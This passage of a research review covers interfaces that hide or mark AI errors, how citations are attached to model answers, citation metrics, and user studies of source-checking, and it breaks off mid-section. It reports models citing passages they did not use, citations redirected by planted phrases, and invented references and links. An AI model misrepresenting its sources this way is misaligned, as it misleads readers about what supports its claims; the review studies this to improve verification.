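*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested whether readers do better when the interface hides errors or marks them. In the study, 148 IBM employees in 22 countries each took the role of a journalist and read four AI-generated biographies of little-known people, in which 43% of the claims had originally been false. They could follow a link to the person's Wikipedia page, which they were told to treat as accurate. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct.

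Each participant saw one of five versions of the answer: unchanged, with the false parts highlighted in orange, with the true parts highlighted in blue, with the false parts replaced by "[..]", or with the false parts made vague. The table shows the average ratings on five-point scales and the share of statements that participants judged correctly.

| Version (Do and Geyer) | Trust in the system | Statements judged correctly | Rated correctness | Rated completeness |
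|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.22 | 78% | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 66% | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 78% | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 86% | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| False parts made vague | 3.87 | 90% | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Removing the errors or making them vague raised trust and ratings of correctness significantly above those for the other three versions. The higher trust was reasonable because the errors were gone. People judged statements significantly better with either of these versions than with the false parts highlighted, but not significantly better than with the plain answer. Do and Geyer's conclusion that hiding errors calibrates trust better than the plain answer is therefore stronger than their results support.

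They also conclude that hiding maintained the perceived quality of the answers. Participants rated the answers least complete when the false parts were missing, but the differences were not significant. With about 30 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss. The participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they were unlikely to notice an important omission, whereas a historian of science would notice at once if the Curie answer left out her professorship.

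The experiment's main limitation is that its filter never made a mistake. The researchers used human labels to decide which parts to hide, and corrected the vague wording by hand. Participants could therefore judge every statement correctly by accepting what the text supported and rejecting everything else. Rubashevskii and colleagues tested filters that removed about 80% of the correct claims. Readers who used the same strategy with those filters would reject most true statements. Rejecting whatever was highlighted in orange would also have worked every time, yet people did worst with highlighting, perhaps because they didn't know how far to trust it. The experiment is good evidence that readers benefit from text without errors, but it did not test whether they benefit from an imperfect filter.

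### Telling readers what is missing

If an interface wrongly highlights a claim, the reader can still check it, but a wrongly deleted claim is no longer there to check. Before the experiment, Do and Geyer asked six people how an interface should show a deletion. Most preferred the short "[..]" to a longer notice or no sign at all, because they wanted to know about the gap without being distracted. Vague wording doesn't show that anything was changed. Someone who reads that Curie died in the 1930s can't tell that the software replaced a specific year because it was uncertain, or that the exact date is easy to look up. Goren and colleagues recommend telling readers when the software has made a claim vaguer, and warn against treating the vaguer version as a verified fact.

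A slider like the one in HILL's mock-up would let readers choose the threshold. A reader of the Curie answer could move it from 0.8 to 0.5 and see the claim about the professorship reappear. A label such as "At most one answer in ten contains an error" would be clearer than a raw agreement score, and conformal calibration could support it. But that guarantee holds only if the tolerance is fixed in advance. It no longer holds if a reader moves the slider until the answer looks complete, because the threshold then depends on the answer.

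Do and Geyer propose a compromise in which the interface hides doubtful text until the reader hovers over the gap. Blurring the text would work similarly. Readers in a hurry would see only the safer claims, and anyone could hover to see a claim that was wrongly hidden. Do and Geyer did not test this design, and it would work only if readers hovered over the gaps. In their experiment, roughly 40% of the time people did not open the Wikipedia link even when the false parts were missing.

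## How citations are attached and how often they hold

Participants in Do and Geyer's experiment could check each biography against a Wikipedia page the researchers had chosen. In a real product, software has to find the source, and the page it links to may not exist, may not support the sentence that cites it, or may itself be wrong.

### Ways to attach a source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model receives the question along with numbered passages from a search, then writes an answer with passage numbers in brackets after its statements. It generates these numbers the same way as the rest of the text, so the passage it cites may not be the one it relied on, if it relied on any.

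In **matching after writing**, the model writes the answer without citations, and software then searches for a passage to match each statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a citation added afterwards cannot reflect how the model produced the answer. The search may also favour pages that repeat an error in the answer. A search for "Marie Curie died in 1936" will probably rank a page containing "1936" above an equally good page containing the correct year, 1934.

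**Exact document spans.** Some developer interfaces, including Anthropic's, have a citation function. The developer supplies documents, and the function returns an answer with the text and location of the sentences cited for each part. The software copies these sentences from the documents, so the model cannot misquote them. An interface can then add provenance links, which lead from a phrase in the answer to the exact passage that supports it.

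**Tracing text to training data.** OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches a model's training data for long word-for-word matches with the model's answer. It works for the institute's own OLMo models because their training data is public. Users can click a highlighted phrase to see documents that contain it. But the model may have learned the fact from documents that word it differently, and a match for "died in 1936" could come from a page about somebody else.

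| Method | What a working link establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval before writing | The model received the passage | Whether the passage supports the statement, and whether the model used it |
| Matching after writing | The passage resembles the statement | Whether the passage supports the statement |
| Exact document spans | The quoted words are in the document | Whether the words support the statement, and whether the model used them |
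| Tracing to training data | The same words are in the training data | Whether the model learned the statement from that document |

None of these links establishes that the statement is true. A model can also write a reference from memory, in which case the source may not exist.

### Citation recall and precision

Two measures describe how well an answer's citations support it:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations ÷ all statements

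citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

Suppose the answer about Marie Curie came with these invented citations:

| Statement | Citations | Supporting citations | Statement supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native of Warsaw, born in 1867 | A biography and an encyclopedia, which both give the city and year | 2 of 2 | Yes |
| Shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | The Nobel Prize website | 1 of 1 | Yes |
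| Won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | The Nobel Prize website | 1 of 1 | Yes |
| First woman professor at the University of Paris | A page that covers only her Nobel Prizes | 0 of 1 | No |
| Died in 1936 | An obituary from 1934 | 0 of 1 | No |

The citations fully support three of the five statements, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations support their statement, so precision is 67%. If the software dropped the two bad citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 60%. A product can therefore achieve high precision by citing only sources that obviously support a statement.

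Recall and precision both measure whether the cited sources support the answer, not whether the answer is true. If the last citation pointed instead to a web page that wrongly gave 1936, recall would rise to 80% and precision to 83%, even though the answer would contain the same error.

The scores also depend on which statements get a citation. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby, a character in the novel *The Choice*, spends in a coma. The model answered "three months" and attached several citations to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none to the duration. Citations like these can raise the precision score, although they cover only what the reader already knew and not the duration the reader asked about.

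Grading thousands of citations by hand is slow, so researchers often use a classifier trained to detect whether one text implies another. The classifier's errors therefore affect the score. Short statements are particularly hard to grade because they depend on context. For example, the classifier can grade a citation on the word "tallest" only if its input also shows that the sentence is about emperor penguins.

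### Support and faithfulness

Citation support is whether the cited passage backs the claim, and citation faithfulness is whether the model used that passage to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" and a document that names Berlin. A model could take the answer from the document and cite it, or it could recall "Berlin" from training and then cite the document because it contains the same answer. The researchers call the second process post-rationalisation. Both processes produce the same answer and citation, so a reader can't tell which one the model used.

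Support matters more to someone who only wants to know whether a claim is true. A passage from a reliable biography confirms that Curie won the 1911 prize whether or not the model used it. Faithfulness matters when people treat the citation as a record of where the answer came from. A doctor may want an answer based on the hospital's current guidelines. If the model answers from memory and then cites a guideline that happens to agree, the citation will look fine until the guideline changes and the model still gives the old answer. Wallat and colleagues add that legal and medical documents can be too complex for readers to confirm support easily, so readers have to rely more on the citation itself.

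### Planting a statement in an irrelevant document

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its maker, Cohere, trained to answer from documents with citations. They used real search questions that Wikipedia can answer, and gave the model five retrieved passages for each one. The test had four steps:

1. The model answers the question with citations.
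2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
3. They add the phrase to a document that the model did not cite for it.
4. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

When the researchers altered a random document, the phrase appeared again in the new answer in 936 cases, and the model cited the altered document in 116 of them, or 12%. A bare phrase at the end of an unrelated document is not evidence, so these citations suggest that the model was matching words. The share was 57% when the researchers altered a document that the model had considered relevant but never cited, and 55% when they altered one that it had cited for something else.

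The experiment had no control condition. Some of the altered documents might have attracted a citation even without the planted phrase, particularly those that the model was already citing for another statement. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a control. They subtracted the rate at which a model cites the passage without the planted words from the rate at which it cites the passage with them:

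effect of planting = share cited with the phrase − share cited without it

The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article about Ledger was still there.

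The control rate was zero by design for passages that the model had retrieved but not cited. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the software always picked the most probable token, so the model repeated its original answer. For passages borrowed from a different question, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2%. With random passages on the same set of search questions, the effect of planting was 10.8 percentage points, close to the 12% that Wallat and colleagues found for Command R+, so their result for random documents seems sound.

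The control made much more difference for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. The researchers had selected these passages for being cited, so the citation rate was 100% without the planted words. With the planted words, it was 79% to 90%, counting any citation of the altered passage. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence reduced the effect to between 11 and 20 points.

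The table shows the main results, which cover passages that the model retrieved but did not cite. The first three sets of questions draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth draws on other web text.

| Question set (Khan and Bhuyan) | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
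| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three sets, but the pooled rate for all three is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Both rates are far below the 57% for Command R+ in the equivalent condition. One possible reason is that Command R+ can attach several citations to a phrase, so an altered document only has to be cited alongside the original, whereas in the later test it had to replace the original.

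The other three columns show search agents that other researchers had trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. None of the agents cited more faithfully than the base model. R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth, by 3 points, and the other differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment would probably have detected a change of 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. One would expect little improvement from a reward that doesn't depend on the citations. However, the agents had learned to run their own searches, and this test gave them five fixed passages. They might cite differently when they choose what to read.

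One in seven is the share of citations that moved when the researchers planted a phrase, which may differ from the share that are unfaithful in normal use. A model could use the Ledger article for its first answer and still switch its citation to the altered passage later. A citation that doesn't move could also be unfaithful, if the model already knew the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because it was following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. The planting test is good evidence that wording alone can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't measure how often this happens when the documents are unaltered.

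### What happens inside the model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause in the model's activations. In June 2026 they published an analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they had instructed to cite a document only if it was relevant. The model answered each question twice, once with a relevant document such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. The researchers then copied activations from one run into the other, one location at a time. After each change, they measured whether the model was more inclined to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

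Many parts of the model contributed to citation. Disrupting one could prevent a citation, but activating one was rarely enough to cause it. An important early step was matching names. The model registered "Uganda" in the document and marked the word when it appeared again in the question. Changing the activations at that second "Uganda" could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there.

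This fits the planting results, since a model that matches names and phrases would be easy to mislead with a planted phrase. But the experiment may exaggerate the role of names, because the unrelated documents were about other subjects and comparing names was enough to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. The researchers also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not tell whether it used the document.

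Amplifying the relevant parts of the model by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. These changes do not alter the model's weights, so an interface could in principle include them, at least with an open model. They are far from ready for that, since on questions that require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

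### References written from memory

Without documents, a model combines likely authors, title and journal into a reference that can look normal. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, measured how often such references are invalid. They asked 13 models, nearly all from 2025, for lists of references in 40 fields of computer science and obtained 331,809 references that their software could read.

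The software searched for each title in academic databases and then on the web. It counted a reference as valid if the closest title it found was more than 90% similar. By this standard, half of the references were invalid. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. The researchers checked 800 of the software's decisions by hand and found only 8 mistakes, all of which were valid references it had rejected.

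Matching titles is a lenient test, because a reference would pass if it had a real title but invented authors, or if it were a real paper unrelated to the sentence citing it. But prompting for 10 to 30 references at once is unlike ordinary use, and Xu and colleagues present their figures as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of everyday error rates. Newer models may also do better.

References to recent publications were the most error-prone. About 28% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. This makes sense because a model's training data contains little or nothing about papers that appeared around the end of its training. When the researchers repeated the prompts, famous papers kept reappearing while invented references tended to change, so a consistency check could catch some of the invented ones.

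Letting the models search online had no consistent effect. This is surprising, because one search can usually confirm a title. The researchers ran the models through a third-party service, so the search tools built into products such as ChatGPT may work better. The models were also poor at telling valid references from invalid ones. When Xu and colleagues gave them 50 of each, with search switched on, they classified only 38% correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

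Some invalid references get into print. Among 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on AI and computer security, 604 contained at least one reference that a manual search confirmed as invalid. The share of such papers averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Language models probably explain part of the rise, but invalid references were already appearing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and 41.5% of the researchers surveyed for the study admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

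### Links in chatbot answers

A chatbot with web search should do better, because it can copy the address of a page it has found, but early products often failed even at this. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* in Columbia Journalism Review. It reported a test of eight search tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini. Each tool received excerpts from 200 news articles and had to identify each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers had picked the articles, so they knew the right answers, and they used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

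AI search engines got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, according to Computing's *AI search engines plagued by inaccuracy*. Grok-3 was wrong on 94%, and over half of the responses from Grok-3 and Gemini included invented or broken links, as Search Engine Land reported. All of these products have changed considerably since, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The test measured whether a tool could identify the source of a given text, not whether a source supports what the tool has written.

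Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, tested whether chatbots' links led to real articles and whether those articles supported the chatbots' summaries. Every day for a month, he asked seven chatbots for the five most important news events in Quebec and a link to a specific article about each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* (2026) reports that he collected 839 links, of which only 311 led to an actual article. The article matched the chatbot's summary in 142 of those cases. That is 46% of the working links but only 17% of all links, so an audit that skips dead links can make a chatbot look much more accurate than it is.

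The research group Just Facts found similar problems in 2026 with the paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude i Grok przyłapane na zmyślaniu. Badacze alarmują*, a Polish news report, gives the main figures. Each chatbot answered 100 questions about American political controversies, worded to draw out false claims popular on the left or the right. The answers contained 419 links, and the group judged 46% of them valid. The share was 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini, 44% for Claude and 32% for Grok.

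Of the 419 links, 104 led to pages that did not exist and 77 led to pages that did not support the claim. These make up 181 of the roughly 226 links the group rejected, so it must have rejected about 45 for other reasons. Excluding links to nonexistent pages would raise the success rate to about 61%.

The answers were much more reliable than the links. Between 73% and 94% of answers were correct, depending on the chatbot and the political leaning of the false claim. Many correct answers must therefore have come with a bad link, as one would expect if a model sometimes generates an answer without a source and adds one afterwards. A reader who treated a dead link as a sign of a false claim would reject many true claims. Just Facts wrote the questions and judged the results itself, and politically loaded questions may be harder to source than others, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary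 use.

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, seem to do better. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which the cited sources did not support about one claim in nine, a citation recall of roughly 89%. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 46%, which is a share of links, not claims.

A working link to an authentic document can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Full Fact describes a case from August 2026 in which Grok cited a Manchester City Council notice about a lease as evidence that preparations for a government office had begun before a particular politician entered Parliament. The notice was real but was not evidence of this. A reader would have to open the document and understand what it was about to discover the error.

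### A faithful citation to an unreliable source

A citation can be both supportive and faithful and still back a false claim. For example, a model might read the wrong date, 1936, on a web page, repeat it and cite the page.

In another of Full Fact's tests, a Gemini model correctly answered that there were no reports of Prince William challenging London's mayor over the city's priorities. It then falsely claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited links to fake news articles as evidence. Such pages are easy to create. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) mentions a journalist who put an invented claim on a personal web page and found AI assistants repeating it as fact within a day.

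Their own study, published in July 2026, compared two ways to choose sources for an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. Iceland was about to hold a referendum on resuming membership talks. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written and editors had approved, and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed most of the answers and flagged any source they considered unfit.

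Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of 187 web answers, or 35%, and in 16 of 262 archive answers, or 6%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it. Of the 110 flags on web sources, 87 were for untrustworthiness. In their comments, reviewers objected most often to partisan outlets, opinion pieces and second-hand reports of a document that the model could have cited directly. A typical web answer had about six sources, so reviewers flagged only around 10% of the citations.

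The archive was safer but covered much less. Its articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and answers drawn from it addressed the question in only 48.5% of reviews, compared with 91.5% for the web. When the archive lacked the information, the model usually reported this. Among answers that did address the question, those from the archive were about as accurate as those from the web, and reviewers more often considered the archive answers fit to publish after minor edits. A designer must choose between a tool that often has no answer and one that nearly always answers but sometimes relies on a source an expert would reject.

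The quality of the writing doesn't help a reader notice such a source. Web answers with a flagged source were not significantly worse than the others at addressing the question, staying on topic, reading well in Icelandic or avoiding hallucinations. Overall, though, reviewers considered 47% of the answers with a flagged source publishable after minor edits, compared with 81% of the rest.

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. In May 2026, it found that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain hidden factual errors, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In 35% of answers about foreign policy, the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT or China's Global Times.

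Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts on foreign affairs and other subjects, so the results depend on how well that model rates accuracy and bias. Anthropic responded that it would like to review the underlying data. A link to a state-controlled outlet also isn't always a mistake. The Global Times, for example, is a poor source for whether a claim is true but a reasonable one for what the Chinese government wants people to believe.

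There is also evidence that chatbots often resist bad sources. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often than the ordinary results. Many of these stories were prominent enough for fact-checkers to have covered them, so a search could turn up a rebuttal, but there may be no rebuttal of a minor error about a physicist's death.

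Telling the model which sites to trust had only a modest effect in Iceland. The researchers ran all the questions with and without a list of preferred sites in the prompt, and the list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21%. Software can enforce such a list by removing all other sites from the search results, but the tool would then be unable to answer some questions, as with the archive.

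Blocking known bad sites can fail because the same material can reappear at a new address. In March 2025 Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The Decoder reports that Copilot then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK.

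## How readers use citations and links to source passages

Even when a chatbot cites only reliable pages, readers have to check its answers against them, and most readers never open the pages. Designers have tried to make checking easier by showing readers the relevant passage. These designs often change how much people look at sources and how much they trust an answer, but few experiments have measured whether the designs help people catch more errors.

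### How often people open a source

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. The software recorded 91,121 visits to Google search pages in March 2025. On 10 and 11 April, the researchers collected the results page for each search and found that about 18% of searches had an AI Overview. Only 1% of visits to those pages led to a click on a source cited in the AI Overview.

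The researchers counted only the first three cited sources, the most a desktop page showed without another click. They also collected the pages up to six weeks after the searches, and some summaries may have changed by then. The true share of visits with a click could therefore be somewhat higher than 1%, but clicking would still be rare.

People who saw a summary also clicked ordinary search results less often (in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary) and ended their browsing session more often (in 26% of visits, compared with 16%). These differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But the data are observational, so they cannot show that the summaries caused the differences. For example, Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a sentence or two can answer.

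When few readers click on citations, almost nobody would notice one that fails to support its claim. But readers who don't click haven't necessarily believed anything false. Someone who searches for the year of Marie Curie's death and reads the correct answer, "1934", loses nothing by not clicking.

People may neglect references even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, presented in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students got no instructions about references. All nine chatbots put references in the text, and seven showed a preview when the reader hovered over one. The highest rates of hovering over and clicking references were about 22% and 12%, both on ChatGPT. Even so, satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots.

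The article does not specify whether these percentages are shares of references or shares of answers. ChatGPT gave 9.5 references per answer on average, so if the students clicked 12% of the references, they opened about one per answer, which would be a reasonable spot check. If they clicked a reference in 12% of the answers, they accepted or rejected about seven answers in eight without opening a reference. The study is also very small, and the chatbots date from July 2025.

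### Trust in answers with citations

Citations can influence people who never open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported significantly more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random and therefore no evidence for the answer.

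People who checked the citations trusted the answers significantly less. Participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer had more reason to look at its sources. Low trust may therefore have led to checking, so the result doesn't show that checking corrects misplaced trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted the link between checking and lower trust, on the theory that people monitor less when they trust more.

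Trust is also only an opinion about an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examined whether people relied on right and wrong answers. In a preliminary study, people thought aloud while using a language model, and three features of its responses affected their reliance: explanations, inconsistencies within the explanations, and sources. Further tests found that these features had different effects:

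- **Explanations** made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones.
- **Clickable sources** increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones.
- **Inconsistencies** in an explanation could reduce reliance on wrong answers when people noticed them.

An inconsistent answer might say that Curie was born in 1867, died in 1936, and was 66 when she died. A reader can find the problem without a source, but only by subtracting the years.

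Clickable sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which confidence displays mostly did not. This is one of the more encouraging findings about any interface feature. It is consistent with the result for random citations, because a reader can use a relevant source to confirm or refute an answer, whereas a random one can only make the answer look better researched. Together, the two studies suggest that whether citations help depends on the quality of the sources, and that readers can't judge that quality without opening them.

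### Linking a phrase to a passage

It can be sensible not to check. If a reader checks claims at random and recognises every error, the average time spent per error found is:

time per error = time per check ÷ share of claims that are false

Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of claims are false and that opening a source and finding the right passage takes 40 seconds. The reader then spends an average of 800 seconds, or over 13 minutes, for each error found. If the interface shows the passage in four seconds, the average falls to 80 seconds. This is why designers try to shorten each check, particularly as models make fewer errors.

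*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) adds provenance links to summaries of medical notes. Its interface shows the summary and the note side by side, with linked phrases of the summary in light blue. When the reader points at a phrase, the phrase and the matching passage in the note turn a deeper blue. Pointing at a passage in the note also highlights the phrase that summarises it, which can help a patient understand a technical term.

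For the claim that Curie died in 1936, such a link would work as follows, with a biography as the source:

1. A language model splits the answer into small claims, including "died in 1936".
2. The model receives the claims and the biography and finds the passage that corresponds to each claim. For this one, it picks "She died on 4 July 1934".
3. The interface stores the positions of the phrase and the passage.
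4. The reader points at "died in 1936", and the sentence with the correct year lights up beside it.

The link exposes the error because the software looks for the passage on the same subject as the claim, even if that passage contradicts it. A tool that linked only to supporting passages would leave "died in 1936" without a link. The reader would then have to notice the missing highlight and guess what it meant. A bad link could also lead to a sentence about the death of Curie's husband, Pierre, which a hurried reader might mistake for support.

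Medical experts reviewed 159 of the links for ten notes and judged 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. In one of the 18, the summary mentioned a sore throat and cough where the note had "rhinopharyngitis", a condition that often but not always causes both. The incorrect links came largely from hallucinations in the summary. Some of these links may still have been useful, because linking a false claim to the passage that contradicts it helps readers spot the error.

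In the experiment, 20 people answered questions about medical notes with and without the links. Most came from a patient and family advisory council. Four questions concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had made real errors, and participants had the links for two of them. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the participant selected all the right options and no others.

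With the links, people answered 70% of these questions correctly (28 of 40), compared with 12.5% (5 of 40) without them. They also took less time, 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Their confidence did not differ significantly with and without links, even though most answers given without links were wrong. On summaries that experts had corrected, 90% of answers were right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

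This is the clearest evidence that links to passages help people deal with errors, but the conditions were favourable. The notes were typically only about 300 words long. More importantly, each question directed people to the part of the summary that contained an error. A patient reading a summary at home has no such question and may never point at the phrase that contains the error. Doctors who reviewed 34 GPT-4 summaries found fabrications in three and unsupported extrapolations in three, so a patient could read several summaries without encountering an error and stop looking for them.

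### Data fields and smallest sufficient passages

When the source is a table or database, a link can point to a single value. Kambhamettu and colleagues describe a design by Hennigen and colleagues in which the text includes symbolic references, which are explicit pointers to fields in the data. For example, if a database record for Curie has a "year of death" field containing 1934, the model could write "She died in" followed by a reference to that field, and the software could insert the year. The model then couldn't miscopy the year, and a reader could point at it to see the field it came from.

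The model could still choose the wrong field, such as the year of Pierre's death, or write a false sentence around a correct value. The design also needs structured data, so it suits a weather report or a table of company results better than a biography, much of which isn't in fields.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes BLIP, a tool that searches ordinary text for the smallest passage that produces the same answer as the full document. The researchers were working with journalists who extract officers' names from police records on the use of force, some of them 35 pages long. BLIP repeatedly sends parts of the document to the model with the original question. It first discards large blocks that the model doesn't need, then removes sentences until removing any other would change the answer.

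BLIP's links are stricter than links to passages that merely look relevant, because the software shows a passage only after testing that it reproduces the answer. When the researchers instead asked three models to identify the sentences behind their answers, the selected sentences reproduced the answer in only 53% to 74% of cases on average. BLIP's passages made up about 3% to 12% of the document. Finding them took roughly 4 to 10 seconds and cost somewhat more than asking the question.

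This test comes closer to citation faithfulness than an ordinary search for matching text, but it doesn't establish that an answer is true. If the model misreads a sentence, it will probably misread it again when given the sentence alone. The test also has trouble with facts that the model learned in training. For example, the model may give the right year for Curie's death without any passage, and the smallest sufficient passage would then be empty.

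Eight people compared BLIP's passages with passages from an ordinary similarity search, using documents from police work, law, science and finance. They rated the usefulness of BLIP's passages 4.75 on average on a five-point scale, and the others 3.1. They judged that BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the others. When people had no passage or an inadequate one, they typically ran two keyword searches and skimmed 18 matches.

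The shortest passage that works for a model can be too short for a person to understand. One passage contained the words "Involved officer: reporting officer" and a name, so it was unclear whether the officer had used force or only written the report. One participant wanted highlighting within long passages to show which sentence supported which part of the answer. The study collected ratings of usefulness, so it doesn't show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers.

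### Colours that indicate which quotes to check

Another way to save effort is to show readers which links are worth opening. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Story Assistant, a writing tool that answers questions using 162 documents on climate storytelling and quotes them in its answers. Software compares each quote with the document it cites and underlines the quote in green if the match is strong, yellow if it is partial, and red if little more than isolated keywords match. Clicking the quote opens the document at the right place.

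In the autumn of 2025, 26 creative professionals edited scripts for 20 minutes with these features and for 20 minutes with numbered citations only. They hovered over citations an average of 21.4 times with the features and 3.5 times without them. With the features, 525 of the 555 hovers were on the new underlines, and hovers on the numbered citations averaged only about 1.2 per person. The underlines covered whole quotes, so some hovers on them may have been accidental, and the rise may overstate the increase in checking.

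Opening a document is a better sign of checking, but it increased much less. People opened an average of 2.6 documents with the colours and 1.8 without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Only views of under 30 seconds became significantly more common. The colours did seem to direct attention well. People who hovered over both kinds of quote did so 3.2 times per underline for weak matches and 0.9 times for strong ones.

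The warnings were unusually accurate. Of 1,340 quotes, 84 had yellow or red underlines, and a manual review found that 79 of these were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong document and paraphrased 6. Checking whether certain words occur in a document is much easier than judging whether a claim is true, which is probably why this method had so few false alarms. A green underline shows only that the document contains the words, and the researchers did not review the green quotes, so the share of errors that received no warning is unknown.

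Trust in the AI rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale. The experiment did not record whether people removed the invented quotes from their scripts, so it is unclear whether the higher trust came with better decisions. The version with colours also had clickable quotes and a map of the document collection, so the colours may not have caused all of the differences.

### Comparing an answer with several papers

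Links from an answer to its sources cannot show what the answer left out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extracting claims from both research papers and a chatbot's answer, then matching the two sets. Beside each answer, the interface lists the papers' relevant claims with their supporting evidence, on teal cards if the answer includes them and on red cards if it doesn't. A bar shows the share of relevant claims that the answer covers.

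The researchers tested the tool with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on four papers about Mars missions. They used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences in the chatbot's answers to passages in the papers. Average trust in the model was 3.68 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler links, on a seven-point scale. But people kept about the same amount of the draft. The measure of reliance was:

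reliance = 1 − number of word changes ÷ number of words in the longer version

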